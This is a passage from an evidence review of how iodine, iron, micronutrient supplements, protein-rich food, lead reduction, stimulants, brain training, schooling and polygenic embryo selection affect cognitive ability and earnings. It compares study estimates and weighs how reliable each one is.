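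Errors in the campaign dates would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one, unless they happened to line up with some other improvement in the same districts. Two checks make that coincidence less likely. Children already born when the capsules arrived gained little or nothing, as expected from the biology of early pregnancy. And when Araújo and colleagues assigned campaign dates at random 1,000 times, at least 95% of the random assignments gave smaller effects than the recorded dates.

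The two sides also disagree less than it seems. Correcting the four choices leaves an effect of roughly 0.1 years in the original data, which is within the census estimate's margin of error of about 0.06 to 0.29 years. The capsules probably added one or two tenths of a year of schooling, rather than half a year.

### School results in China and Denmark

China made iodised salt mandatory nationwide in October 1994. *A Bit of Salt, a Trace of Life* (Deng and Lindeboom, 2019) compared rural children conceived before and after the change, in provinces with more and less goitre. All the children surveyed, including those who had left school, took the same maths and vocabulary tests. Girls' scores rose by 15% for every 12 percentage points in a province's initial goitre rate, and girls also stayed at school longer. Boys' scores hardly changed.

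Goitre was about as common in boys as in girls, so a difference in deficiency is unlikely to be the reason. Deng and Lindeboom think the reason is how parents treated their children. Families that favoured sons may already have been giving struggling boys extra help, which they could direct elsewhere once the boys no longer needed it. Boys did improve on measures of non-cognitive skills, and girls gained most in areas where people held the most traditional views about women.

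If this is right, the same biological gain can lead to quite different results depending on how families respond. But the provinces with the most goitre were mostly in the west and north, and anything else that helped girls there after 1994 would look like an effect of iodine. The study also has no data on earnings, since it covers school-age children.

Evidence from Denmark shows how iodine affects people who are already teenagers. The government banned shops from selling iodised salt until 1998, but by 2001 it required the salt to be used. Drinking water had been an important source of iodine, and it contained between 1 and 67 micrograms per litre, depending on the municipality. *Cognitive Consequences of Iodine Deficiency in Adolescence* (Serena, 2021) compared the final grades of about 309,000 high-school students in places with iodine-poor and iodine-rich water.

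Grades in the iodine-poor places rose by 6–9% of a standard deviation relative to the others. A change of that size on an IQ scale would be about one point. The gain was about twice as large among the weakest quarter of students as among the strongest. It was about the same for students who first had iodised salt at 6 as for those who first had it shortly before their exams. If iodine had helped by improving brain development over many years, the students who started earlier should have gained more, so Serena concludes that it helped by restoring normal metabolism.

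That would make salt iodisation useful much sooner, because the workforce would benefit before a new generation grew up. Serena suggests that adults may benefit in the same way, though the study included no adult workers.

The timing raises one doubt about whether iodine caused the rise in grades. Grades began to rise in 1999, when the voluntary scheme had increased people's average intake by less than 10 micrograms a day, a small fraction of the increase under the later compulsory scheme. Serena replies that the first small increase may do the most good, because it relieves the worst shortages. This is plausible, but such an early rise could also have another cause.

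### Which results apply to poor countries today?

The Swiss and Tanzanian results come from places with far more deficiency than most countries have now, so iodising the rest of the world's salt should bring smaller gains per person. Deficiency in the Danish municipalities was closer to the mild and moderate levels seen today, but the students studied there had already reached an academic high school in a rich country. Serena's prediction that severely deficient students would gain 0.6 standard deviations also goes well beyond anything in the Danish data.

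The American pattern depended on many women without paid work and employers ready to hire them. Tanzania had no such reserve, since 68% of the women in the census sample were already working. Iodine there changed what work people did but not whether they worked. A country where few women have paid jobs might see a result closer to the American one, but only if jobs are available to them.

In Tanzania, children have to pass an exam to enter secondary school. If places are limited, some of the children who got more schooling because of iodine may have taken places that would otherwise have gone to other children.

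The Tanzanian census study deserves the most weight for poor countries, despite the doubts about its dates. Its estimate of about 2% for income is similar to the 1–2% in Switzerland and the rough figure of 2.8% for American men. All three estimates are probably somewhat low, because they rely on imprecise measures of who was deficient. The people compared also mostly got iodine later in childhood, so the comparisons miss most of any benefit from iodine after birth.

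Allowing for that, a reasonable estimate is that correcting a moderate or severe deficiency in mothers raises their children's adult earnings by 2–4%. This is well below Sandberg's 10%, and it matches a gain of about 4 IQ points if each point raises earnings by 0.5% to 1%. For mild deficiency, where the IQ gain itself is in doubt, the effect on earnings could be zero.

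## Do iron, better diets and less lead have similar effects?

Iron supplements, extra food and less exposure to lead may each raise children's test scores by a few IQ points, roughly as much as iodine does in a moderately deficient country. As with iodine, the children who gain are mostly those who were anaemic, underfed or exposed to lead. There is less evidence on earnings, and the most impressive wage result, from Guatemala, is too large for higher intelligence to explain.

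### Iron for adults and for children

Iron can raise an adult's output within months. The body needs iron to make haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. People who are very short of iron make too little haemoglobin, a condition called iron-deficiency anaemia, and tire quickly during physical work. *Causal Effect of Health on Labor Market Outcomes* (Thomas and colleagues, 2006) describes a large randomised trial in Java that compared weekly iron tablets with a placebo. Among self-employed men who had been short of iron, those who took the tablets earned more per hour. This gain in productivity probably came from stamina rather than intelligence.

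The other path is through children's brain development. Caballero-Apaza, Arbildo-Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of iron supplements on cognitive development in children*, explain that nerve cells need iron to produce energy, to grow their fatty sheaths and to make chemical messengers such as dopamine. In trials, the clearest gains from iron are among schoolchildren, although the brain's early growth suggests that infants should benefit most. The brain reaches 80% of its adult weight by the age of two, according to Nyaradi, Li and colleagues (2013) in *The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood*.

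*Effect of Oral Iron Supplementation on Cognitive Function among Children and Adolescents* pooled nine trials from poorer countries, with 1,196 participants aged 5 to 19. Iron supplements raised intelligence scores by 0.47 standard deviations, or 7 IQ points, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 12 points.

Nearly all of the benefit from iron goes to anaemic children. Caballero-Apaza and colleagues compared 17 earlier reviews, two of which reported intelligence separately for anaemic children and others. In one, iron raised anaemic children's scores by 0.79 standard deviations (12 IQ points) and other children's by 0.01 standard deviations. In the other, anaemic children gained 4.6 points and other children gained 0.1.

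The contrast between the two groups is more reliable than the size of the gain. Caballero-Apaza and colleagues rated both reviews behind these intelligence figures as low-confidence, though they say high-confidence reviews support a small benefit in anaemic children. They also found no consistent improvement in school achievement. *Effects of iron intake on neurobehavioural outcomes in African children* counted 24 trials of iron and cognitive development outside Africa. Three found a benefit, six found one only in children with iron-deficiency anaemia, and 15 found none. Small trials often miss real effects, so this count doesn't show that iron has no effect, but it makes a 12-point gain hard to believe. A gain of about 5 points is a more reasonable estimate for anaemic schoolchildren, and it may not last.

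The results in younger children are worse. Pasricha and co-authors (2021), in *Benefits and Risks of Iron Interventions in Infants in Rural Bangladesh*, gave 3,300 eight-month-olds daily iron syrup, a powder containing iron and other micronutrients, or a placebo for three months. Both treatments reduced anaemia, but neither improved the infants' cognitive scores. *Long-Term Effects of Multiple-Micronutrient Supplementation During Pregnancy, Lactation, and Early Childhood* (William, Lachat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Nepal that gave children under three either a placebo or a combination of iron, folic acid and zinc. At seven to nine, the treated group scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

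Perhaps eight months is already too late to prevent the damage, or three months of treatment is too short. Tests of infants are also a poor guide to later intelligence. Alternatively, iron may help schoolchildren the way iodine seems to, by relieving a current shortage that makes it harder to concentrate. In that case they would lose the gain if they became deficient again.

### Why fortified salt disappointed in Bihar

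Salt already carries iodine to most of the world, so adding iron to it is an obvious idea. Banerjee, Barnhardt and Duflo (2018), in *Can Iron-Fortified Salt Control Anemia?*, tested this in 400 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, where 45% of the people studied were anaemic. In 200 of the villages, chosen at random, shops sold salt with both iron and iodine. According to NutraIngredients-Asia's *Food fortification 'not viable' to combat iron-deficiency anaemia among the poor* (2018), this salt cost half the usual retail price for two and a half years, and some households in 62 of the 200 villages received it free for almost two years.

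The salt did very little, though adolescents improved slightly. The sales experiment was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 2.5 percentage points in the share of people with anaemia, or 3.7 points among those who had been anaemic at the start. Banerjee and colleagues say the results were disappointing because relatively few families used the salt, and because it had little effect on most people even when they ate it more regularly.

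Iron can help anaemic children yet barely raise the average score. Suppose it raises an anaemic child's score by 5 points and does nothing for other children. If 45% of children are anaemic, treating all of them raises the average by 2.25 points. If only a third of families use the product (an invented figure), the average gain is 0.75 points, too small for most trials to detect. The dose matters too, because fortified food contains much less iron than a tablet. Iron also can't cure every case of anaemia. Iron deficiency causes nearly half of cases, according to *Effects of iron supplementation on cognitive development in school-age children* (Gutema, Sorrie and colleagues, 2023), and infections and other deficiencies cause much of the rest.

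Schools can overcome low use of double-fortified salt by cooking with it, as VoxDev's *Double-fortified salt and anaemia among schoolchildren in India* recommends. Krämer, Kumar and Vollmer (2021), in *Improving child health and cognition*, tested this in Indian primary schools. Anaemia fell by about a fifth, but the children did not do significantly better on cognitive or school tests. So even a programme that reaches children and reduces anaemia may not measurably raise their ability.

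### Several micronutrients at once, before birth

Women who are short of iron are often short of other nutrients. The SUMMIT trial tested whether giving pregnant women a broader supplement would help their children. Between 2001 and 2004 it enrolled 31,290 pregnant women on the Indonesian island of Lombok and randomly assigned their midwives to hand out one of two daily capsules. One contained iron and folic acid, the standard treatment. The other contained the same amounts of both plus 13 more vitamins and minerals, including zinc and iodine. Because both groups received the same amount of iron, the trial measures only the effect of the 13 extra nutrients.

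Prado, Sebayang and colleagues (2017) tested 2,879 of the children at ages 9 to 12 for *Maternal multiple micronutrient supplementation and other biomedical and socioenvironmental influences*. Their measure of general intellectual ability combined tests of general knowledge, naming pictures and copying patterns with blocks. The table shows how much higher children scored on this measure if their mothers took the broader capsule.

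| Group of children | Gain in standard deviations | Approximate IQ points | Margin of error in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 0.09 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.3 |
| Mothers undernourished in pregnancy | 0.12 | 1.8 | −0.3 to 3.9 |
| Mothers anaemic in pregnancy | 0.18 | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.7 |

Only the result for anaemic mothers is statistically significant. Since both capsules contained the same iron, these mothers' anaemia was probably a sign that they lacked other nutrients too.

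Prado and colleagues made 21 such comparisons, covering seven abilities in three groups, and two were significant. Chance alone would produce about one. They put more weight on the finding that 18 of the 21 differences favoured the broader capsule. But the three groups overlap, and a child who does well on one test tends to do well on others, so the 21 results are not independent. However, the broader capsule also reduced deaths in the first three months by 18%, and by 38% among babies of anaemic mothers. As with the iodine capsules in Tanzania, the survival of frailer babies could have hidden some of the benefit to children's abilities.

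Home life was more closely related to the children's scores than any of the biological factors. Differences in parents' education, income, stimulation at home and mothers' depression were associated with gaps of up to 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for factors such as premature birth. But these conditions were not assigned at random, and educated parents may pass on ability in other ways, so improving the home might close much less of the gap.

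William and colleagues set the SUMMIT result beside other long-term trials. Five of them compared a supplement of many vitamins or minerals in pregnancy with iron and folic acid alone, and tested the children's intelligence between the ages of 7 and 14:

| Trial | Iodine in the supplement? | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| China | yes | +0.13 |
| Indonesia (SUMMIT) | yes | +0.09 |
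| Nepal, second trial | yes | +0.09 |
| Tanzania | no | −0.02 |
| Nepal, first trial | no | −0.26 |

William and colleagues thought the trials too different to combine formally. A rough average that gives more weight to the more precise results is 0.07 standard deviations, or 1 IQ point. For the three supplements with iodine, the average is 1.6 points. Iodine may explain the difference, but five trials are too few to establish that. The first Nepal trial also lost many participants, and its supplement contained twice as much zinc as the three with iodine. The extra zinc may have interfered with iron absorption.

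Even the Chinese result, the only clearly positive one, is inconsistent over time. *Maternal antenatal multiple micronutrient supplementation for long-term health benefits in children* reports that children from the same trial showed no difference in cognitive scores at about age nine, before the gain appeared at 10 to 14. None of these follow-ups covers adult work, although the SUMMIT children are now in their early to mid-twenties.

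### The Guatemalan drinks

One food experiment does have results for adult wages. From 1969 to 1977, researchers in rural Guatemala offered free drinks every day to everyone in four villages. Two villages got *atole*, a gruel rich in protein. The other two got *fresco*, a sweet drink with no protein and about a third as much energy. For most of the experiment, both drinks contained the same added vitamins and minerals.

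Researchers traced the children about 30 years later. *The impact of improving nutrition during early childhood on education among Guatemalan adults* (Maluccio et al., 2009) found that those from the *atole* villages scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in both reading and non-verbal reasoning, or about 4 IQ points. The gains were similar for men and women. *Effect of a nutrition intervention during early childhood on economic productivity in Guatemalan adults* (Hoddinott et al., 2008) found that men who could drink *atole* from birth to the age of two earned 46% more per hour, but women's wages did not rise.

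Higher intelligence can explain only a small part of that 46%. At 1% of output per IQ point, 4 points would raise output by 4%, or by 12% at the upper limit of 3% per point. Children who drank *atole* when they were small also grew taller, and men who are bigger and healthier can do more physical work. The women made similar gains on the tests but did not earn more. They may have had fewer jobs that used the ability, or the men's extra pay may have come largely from strength.

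The wage estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from about 11% to 80%. The experiment involved hundreds of children but only four villages. If a new road or employer had benefited the two *atole* villages, no statistical method could fully separate that from the effect of the drink.

Both drinks in the Guatemalan study contained micronutrients, so the result is evidence for protein and calories in the first two or three years of life, which cost far more to supply than iodine. The study is sometimes mistakenly treated as support for cheap micronutrients.

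### Lead

Preventing lead exposure also protects intelligence, although lead is a poison rather than a missing nutrient. Lead can take the place of calcium in the body and passes through the placenta and into the brain. Petrol no longer contains lead, but children still take it in from battery recycling, paint, old pipes and adulterated spices. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children’s Learning*, report that more than half of children in low-income countries have over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), compared with 3% in high-income countries.

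The best-known estimate of the global damage from lead is by the economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana. They calculated that children under five lost a total of 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019 (WYSO, 2023). They put the economic cost at $6 trillion, or 6.9% of world output, with a range from $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion (MDedge). Most of this is the value placed on adult deaths from heart disease. The future income children lose through lower IQ comes to about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $1,700 per point.

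Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, used a similar method and explain how such an estimate works:

1. Estimate how much lead children in each country have in their blood. Many countries have no measurements, so models fill the gaps.
2. Convert blood lead into lost IQ points, using studies that compare children with different exposure.
3. Convert lost points into lost lifetime earnings. Chen and colleagues start from American figures and adjust them for how well each country's employers reward education.
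4. Multiply by the number of children and by average income.

Chen and colleagues estimate the loss at $3.4 trillion a year, just over 2% of world output, but different assumptions give figures from $780 billion to $4.9 trillion. Their total is higher than Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's partly because it covers everyone up to age 19. They also multiply by income per person as if these children already produced an average share of output, so the total is a future loss at today's incomes rather than money missing now.

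The third step is weak because the link between IQ and pay is uncertain in poor countries. The charity LEEP, which campaigns against lead paint, therefore halves the income effect in its model, as it explains in *How Much Economic Productivity Does Lead Exposure Cost the World?*

The second step is disputed too. Researchers can't expose children to lead at random, and children with more lead in their blood tend to be poorer and have less-educated parents. Crawfurd and colleagues pooled 286 estimates from 47 studies of IQ, reading and maths to see how much these differences affect the results. They assumed that each proportional increase in lead does the same harm, so going from 2 to 4 µg/dL does as much harm as going from 20 to 40. They measure increases in natural log units, each of which multiplies blood lead by about 2.7.

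Crawfurd and colleagues found a simple average loss of 0.23 standard deviations per log unit, or 3.4 IQ points. The estimate fell to 0.15 after they allowed for publication bias and for studies that ignored parents' education or income. Further adjustments, such as for how each study measured lead and whether it took place in a rich country, reduced it to 0.12, or about 1.7 points. That last figure has a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they use it as their benchmark. The research has since appeared in a journal as *The Effect of Lead Exposure on Children’s Learning in the Developing World* (2025).

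Other evidence makes a zero effect unlikely. In experiments, lead impairs learning in animals. In Rhode Island, a natural experiment based on the removal of lead from nearby homes implies a loss of 0.13 standard deviations per log unit, almost the same as the benchmark. In that study and several others, the natural experiment gave a larger effect than a simple comparison in the same data. Simple comparisons probably understate the harm because a blood test detects only recent exposure.

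The evidence from poorer countries is newer. The Center for Global Development's *New Data on Causal Effects of Lead on Learning in Developing Countries* describes two studies of exam results after battery recycling began nearby. Scores fell by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations in Mexico and by about 0.05 in Kenya, relative to places without new recycling. The benchmark predicted falls of 0.10 to 0.17 in Mexico and 0.06 to 0.11 in Kenya. The Center calls this "very close", but both falls were smaller than predicted, and neither study measured lead in children's blood.

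If the benchmark is right, lowering blood lead from the average in poorer countries, 5.3 µg/dL, to the American level of 0.5 would raise scores by 0.28 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. If each point raises output by 0.5% to 1%, that would add 2–4%. Chen and colleagues estimate the loss from lead at 7% of lifetime earnings in the median country and 12% in Africa. Their estimate is higher because it assumes larger effects on IQ or earnings. It covers only cognitive damage, but lead also makes children more impulsive and more likely to commit crimes later, which could add to the loss.

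No programme has reduced blood lead in a poor country to American levels, and results vary enormously. In Zamfara, Nigeria, a clean-up of severely polluted villages reduced children's blood lead from 149 to 15 µg/dL, which by the benchmark is worth about 4 IQ points. In Georgia, testing and advice to parents reduced it from 9.6 to 6.8 µg/dL, worth about 0.6 points. Both figures compare levels before and after the programme, so other changes may have contributed. In trials, iron supplements lowered blood lead by 0.31 µg/dL, which is worth about a tenth of an IQ point for a child at the average level (Crawfurd and Mitchell, 2026).

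### How the interventions compare

The cognitive gains below are judgements based on the evidence above, for people who need the intervention.

| Intervention | Who benefits | Cognitive gain | Evidence on earnings | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron for schoolchildren | Anaemic children | About 5 IQ points, perhaps temporary | None from these trials | Moderate that it helps, low on the size |
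| Iron for infants | Less anaemia, but no clear cognitive benefit | About 0 | None | Moderate |
| Iron for adults | Workers short of iron, especially in physical jobs | Not the main benefit | Higher hourly earnings among self-employed men in Java | Moderate |
| Multiple micronutrients in pregnancy, instead of iron and folic acid | Mainly children of anaemic mothers | 0–2 points, or about 3 if the mother is anaemic | None yet | Low to moderate |
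| Protein-rich food before age three | Underfed children | About 4 points | Men's hourly wages 46% higher, women's unchanged | Low, with only four villages |
| Less lead | Exposed children | About 1 point each time blood lead halves | Calculated from IQ, not observed | High that lead does harm, low on the size |

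## Can healthy, well-nourished people be made more intelligent?

Extra schooling raises healthy people's test scores by a few points, and choosing among embryos probably would too. No drug, training programme or device has been shown to produce a lasting gain in general ability. Improving a healthy brain is harder than treating iodine deficiency, where doctors know what the brain lacks, because it means improving a system that already works.

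### The objection from evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask why, if a change would improve people, they have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Suppose a pill improves memory by raising the level of some brain chemical. Mutations that raise it by the same amount have probably appeared many times, and they should have spread if better memory helped people to survive and have children. Their failure to spread suggests that the change has a hidden drawback.

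Bostrom and Sandberg take the challenge seriously but argue that some enhancements can meet it, for one of three reasons:

- **Conditions have changed.** The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns about 60%. A hungrier brain was dangerous when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries could easily spare the calories. Caesarean sections have also loosened the limit that the birth canal sets on a baby's head.
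- **People want things that natural selection does not reward.** Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Greater mathematical ability may never have done that, yet people may have good reasons to want it.
- **Some improvements are out of evolution's reach, or need more time.** No animal could evolve silicon chips. Even a useful mutation spreads slowly. If it is recessive and raises fitness by 0.1%, it needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to get from 0.01% of a population to half.

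Meeting the challenge removes one reason to expect a method to fail. It doesn't show that the method works, but it does help rank the methods. Stimulants look doubtful because the sleep they prevent does more than save energy. Embryo selection looks better because it needs no new design. People already differ in intelligence partly for genetic reasons, and parents would be choosing among children they could have had anyway.

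### Stimulants and modafinil

Some students and professionals take methylphenidate (Ritalin) or dextroamphetamine, both prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or modafinil, prescribed for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who had slept normally. On average, methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect.

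Those gains come from laboratory tasks that people did soon after taking a dose, so they are not gains in IQ, though they would equal about 3 and 2 points on an IQ scale. They also vary by mental ability. Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention by about 0.4 standard deviations each, while modafinil's clearest benefit was in updating the contents of memory. Earlier estimates were much higher. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an effect of 1.4 standard deviations for methylphenidate but concludes that drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

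Most tasks in such studies are simple, such as memorising numbers. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task closer to difficult office work. They gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 a single dose of each of the three drugs and a placebo, in four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. In each session the participants worked on "knapsack" problems. They saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a dollar value, and had up to four minutes to pick the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit.

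The drugs made people try harder. They took about 50% longer on methylphenidate, according to Good Morning America, and moved about six more items in and out of the knapsack. Dextroamphetamine had similar effects, while the increases on modafinil were too small to be sure of. Despite the extra effort, participants found the best solution about as often as on the placebo, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. The value they gained per move, the study's measure of the quality of effort, fell on all three drugs.

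That last measure makes the drugs look somewhat worse than they were. If people make more moves and end up with much the same knapsack, the gain per move has to fall, even if their useful moves are as good as before. The first full knapsack people put together also had less in common with the best one, which is better evidence of a real decline. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people's searches more random.

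Participants who did best on the placebo also tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers moved up. With methylphenidate, the correlation between a person's productivity on the drug and on the placebo was −0.43. Luck alone could weaken the correlation but would not make it negative. If that pattern holds more widely, stimulants would be least useful to the scientists whom Bostrom imagined taking a drug that improved cognition by 1%. But the participants took one fairly high dose of an unfamiliar drug, and knapsack problems reward a systematic approach more than many jobs do.

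A chess study found a more favourable result. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke and colleagues (2017) had 39 players take each substance and a placebo before 15-minute games against a computer. All three substances made players think for longer, so they lost more games on time, and their overall results did not improve. Excluding games lost on time, players scored higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. Thinking for longer may help when time allows.

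Modafinil is more clearly useful for people who are short of sleep. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) cites studies in which it improved the attention of sleep-deprived doctors and pilots. This is closer to correcting a temporary deficit than to enhancement. Naps worked better than modafinil over 48 hours without a night's sleep.

### Brain training and electrical stimulation

People get much better at almost any mental task they practise. But to raise productivity in general, the improvement would have to carry over to tasks they have not practised, which psychologists call transfer.

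Memory techniques can produce large but narrow gains. In the "method of loci", a person imagines walking through a building and leaving a vivid image in each room as a reminder of one item. Bostrom and Sandberg's 2009 review describes a study of memory champions in which nearly all the champions used this method, and their brains had no unusual anatomy. The technique works well for strings of digits, but the review found no sign that such methods help with complex everyday activities.

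Computerised training has the same limitation. In *Putting brain training to the test* (Owen and colleagues, 2010), 11,430 people practised online several times a week for six weeks. They improved on every task they practised but not on other tasks, even closely related ones. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold and use several things in mind at once. They found no convincing improvement in intelligence, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group also did some kind of training, even though working memory had seemed a better target because it contributes to so much reasoning. Studies that compare trained people with untrained people often report larger gains, because the trained group expects to improve and tries harder.

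Electrical stimulation usually means passing a weak current between electrodes on the scalp to make the nerve cells underneath either more or less likely to fire. A 2015 review by Horvath, Forte and Carter found that a single session had no reliable effect on healthy people's cognition, though other researchers objected to how the review grouped studies. The method may still help people learn a particular task, but nobody has shown that it raises general intelligence.

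### A year of school

The evidence for schooling is far stronger. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. An extra year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the method used to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of able children to stay in school longer.

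| Method | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Comparing adults who had equal scores as children but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
| Comparing people before and after a change in the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Comparing children of nearly the same age on either side of the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 |

The average estimate was 3.4 points. The 5.2-point estimate is the least useful guide to adult ability because it comes from children tested while still at school, and some of their advantage may fade. The 2.1-point estimate is a better guide because it comes from natural experiments with older people. The estimate from Norway's reform, 3.7 points a year, is on the high side for that method.

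At 2 points a year, two more years of school would raise scores as much as iodine does in a moderately deficient population. The gain seems to last, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found benefits even in old age. But data from the Scottish cohort born in 1936 suggest that the gain may be in particular skills rather than general ability. The reforms mostly kept teenagers at school who would otherwise have left early, so they provide little evidence about giving a graduate a seventeenth year of education, which is the choice rich countries increasingly face.

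### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. Parents with several healthy embryos can have each one's DNA tested. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

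The expected gain in IQ, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is:

expected gain = 15 × r × 0.71 × k

- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.
- r is the accuracy of the score. It is the number of standard deviations by which IQ rises when the score rises by one, measured between siblings.
- 0.71 reflects how much siblings differ. The scores of a couple's embryos spread out around the parents' average, as *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping with UK Biobank* found in real IVF families. Their variance is about half that of the whole population, and the square root of a half is 0.71. If the parents are genetically similar in ways that affect intelligence, the figure is lower.
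- k is how far the best of the embryos is likely to be above their average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

If a couple has ten embryos and r is 0.45, the expected gain is 15 × 0.45 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 7 IQ points. The table gives the expected gain for other numbers of embryos and three values of r.

| Embryos | r = 0.22 | r = 0.36 | r = 0.45 |
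|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 12.0 |

Choosing from twenty embryos instead of ten adds less than 2 IQ points to the expected gain. The sceptical article *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* considers even ten healthy embryos optimistic. The best embryo may also fail to produce a pregnancy. If the parents then use the second best of ten, the expected gain at an r of 0.45 falls from about 7 points to 5.

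The 7 points are an average over many families. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as they typically do, a randomly chosen sibling would still have a 30% chance of turning out more intelligent than the selected child.

### How accurate are the scores?

The lowest value of r in the table, 0.22, is for the scores available in 2022, which explained 4.9% of the variation in IQ. The other two come from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings. Testing on siblings is essential because a score can predict well across a population partly by reflecting which families are better off, and that doesn't help in choosing between two embryos from the same family. The new score still predicted fairly well between siblings, with an r of 0.36, compared with 0.41 across the population.

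The paper then raises 0.36 to about 0.45 because the test was unreliable. The British volunteers answered only 13 questions in a few minutes, and people who took the test twice often got rather different results. This random variation makes the score look less accurate than it is, just as it makes the link between IQ and pay look weaker. The correction is sound in principle, since parents care about a child's ability rather than the child's result on a short test. A separate analysis that combined several tests gave 0.44.

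The main reason for caution is that outsiders cannot reproduce the score, because its owner, Herasight, has kept the formula secret. RiotIQ's post about the paper describes Herasight as an embryo selection company. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it disclosed the details. However, the paper reports that a score built from public data supports its general conclusions.

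*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 6 points. It assumes a perfect predictor of the 14% of variation in cognitive scores that common genetic variants explained in a 2022 study of siblings. Herasight's score explains nearly 13% before the correction, which gives almost the same gain. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at 9 points because it assumed that such variants explain at least a third of the variation, a figure from the whole population rather than from siblings.

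The sceptical article calls a 6-point gain "not very effective" and notes that one person's score typically changes by 8 points between tests a month apart. That comparison is fair for a single family. Across thousands of children, though, the random changes cancel out and the average score would still rise by 6 points, which is more than iodine adds in most iodine-deficient countries.

The most widely advertised figure is larger. The American company Nucleus Genomics projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If this is the gap between the highest and lowest scorers, it implies an r of about 0.44, close to Herasight's corrected value. But without the test, parents would on average get an average embryo, so the expected gain from using it would be half the gap, or about 7 points.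 If 14.3 points were the gain over an average embryo, r would have to be nearly 0.9, which is not credible.

*A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) reports that doctors and geneticists have urged caution about Nucleus. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) adds that professional organisations call this kind of embryo selection premature and reckless, while scientists are divided. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score should be before companies may sell it, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products.

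All of these estimates come from people who are already alive. The first children whose parents selected them for intelligence are too young to provide a useful test. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* explains that a score may predict less well for embryos if the environment changes before they grow up, and that selecting for one trait can alter others. Encouragingly, children with higher scores in the 2026 paper had fewer symptoms of ADHD and no significant increase in autistic traits, though these comparisons were between families rather than siblings.

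The scores also work less well for people whose ancestors were not European, because most of the DNA data come from Europeans. In American children, the new score's effect was 66% as large among African Americans as among European Americans, and about 59% as large among East Asian Americans, though only 136 East Asian American children were studied. The 7-point gain would shrink to about 5 points for African Americans and 4 points for East Asian Americans.

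Some evidence suggests that a higher score matters beyond tests. Within pairs of British siblings, a score one standard deviation higher went with 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.10 standard deviations more family income. Picking the best of ten embryos raises the score by about one standard deviation.

### What embryo selection could do for a country

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) concluded in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* that embryo selection alone may have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years. Simple arithmetic supports this conclusion. If 3% of a generation came from the best of ten embryos and gained 7 IQ points each, the generation's average would rise by 0.2 points. If each point raises output per hour by 1%, output per hour would be about 0.2% higher once that generation made up the workforce.

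The effect would be larger at the top of the IQ range. If the parents are otherwise typical, the number of people in that generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 7%. That could matter for science if a few very able people make many of the discoveries.

Few people may use embryo selection. IVF is expensive and unpleasant, and few couples would go through it only to have a more intelligent child. In surveys from 2004 to 2015 that *Iterated embryo selection* cites, 13% to 28% of people approved of selecting embryos for intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that many people also disapproved of IVF before it became common.

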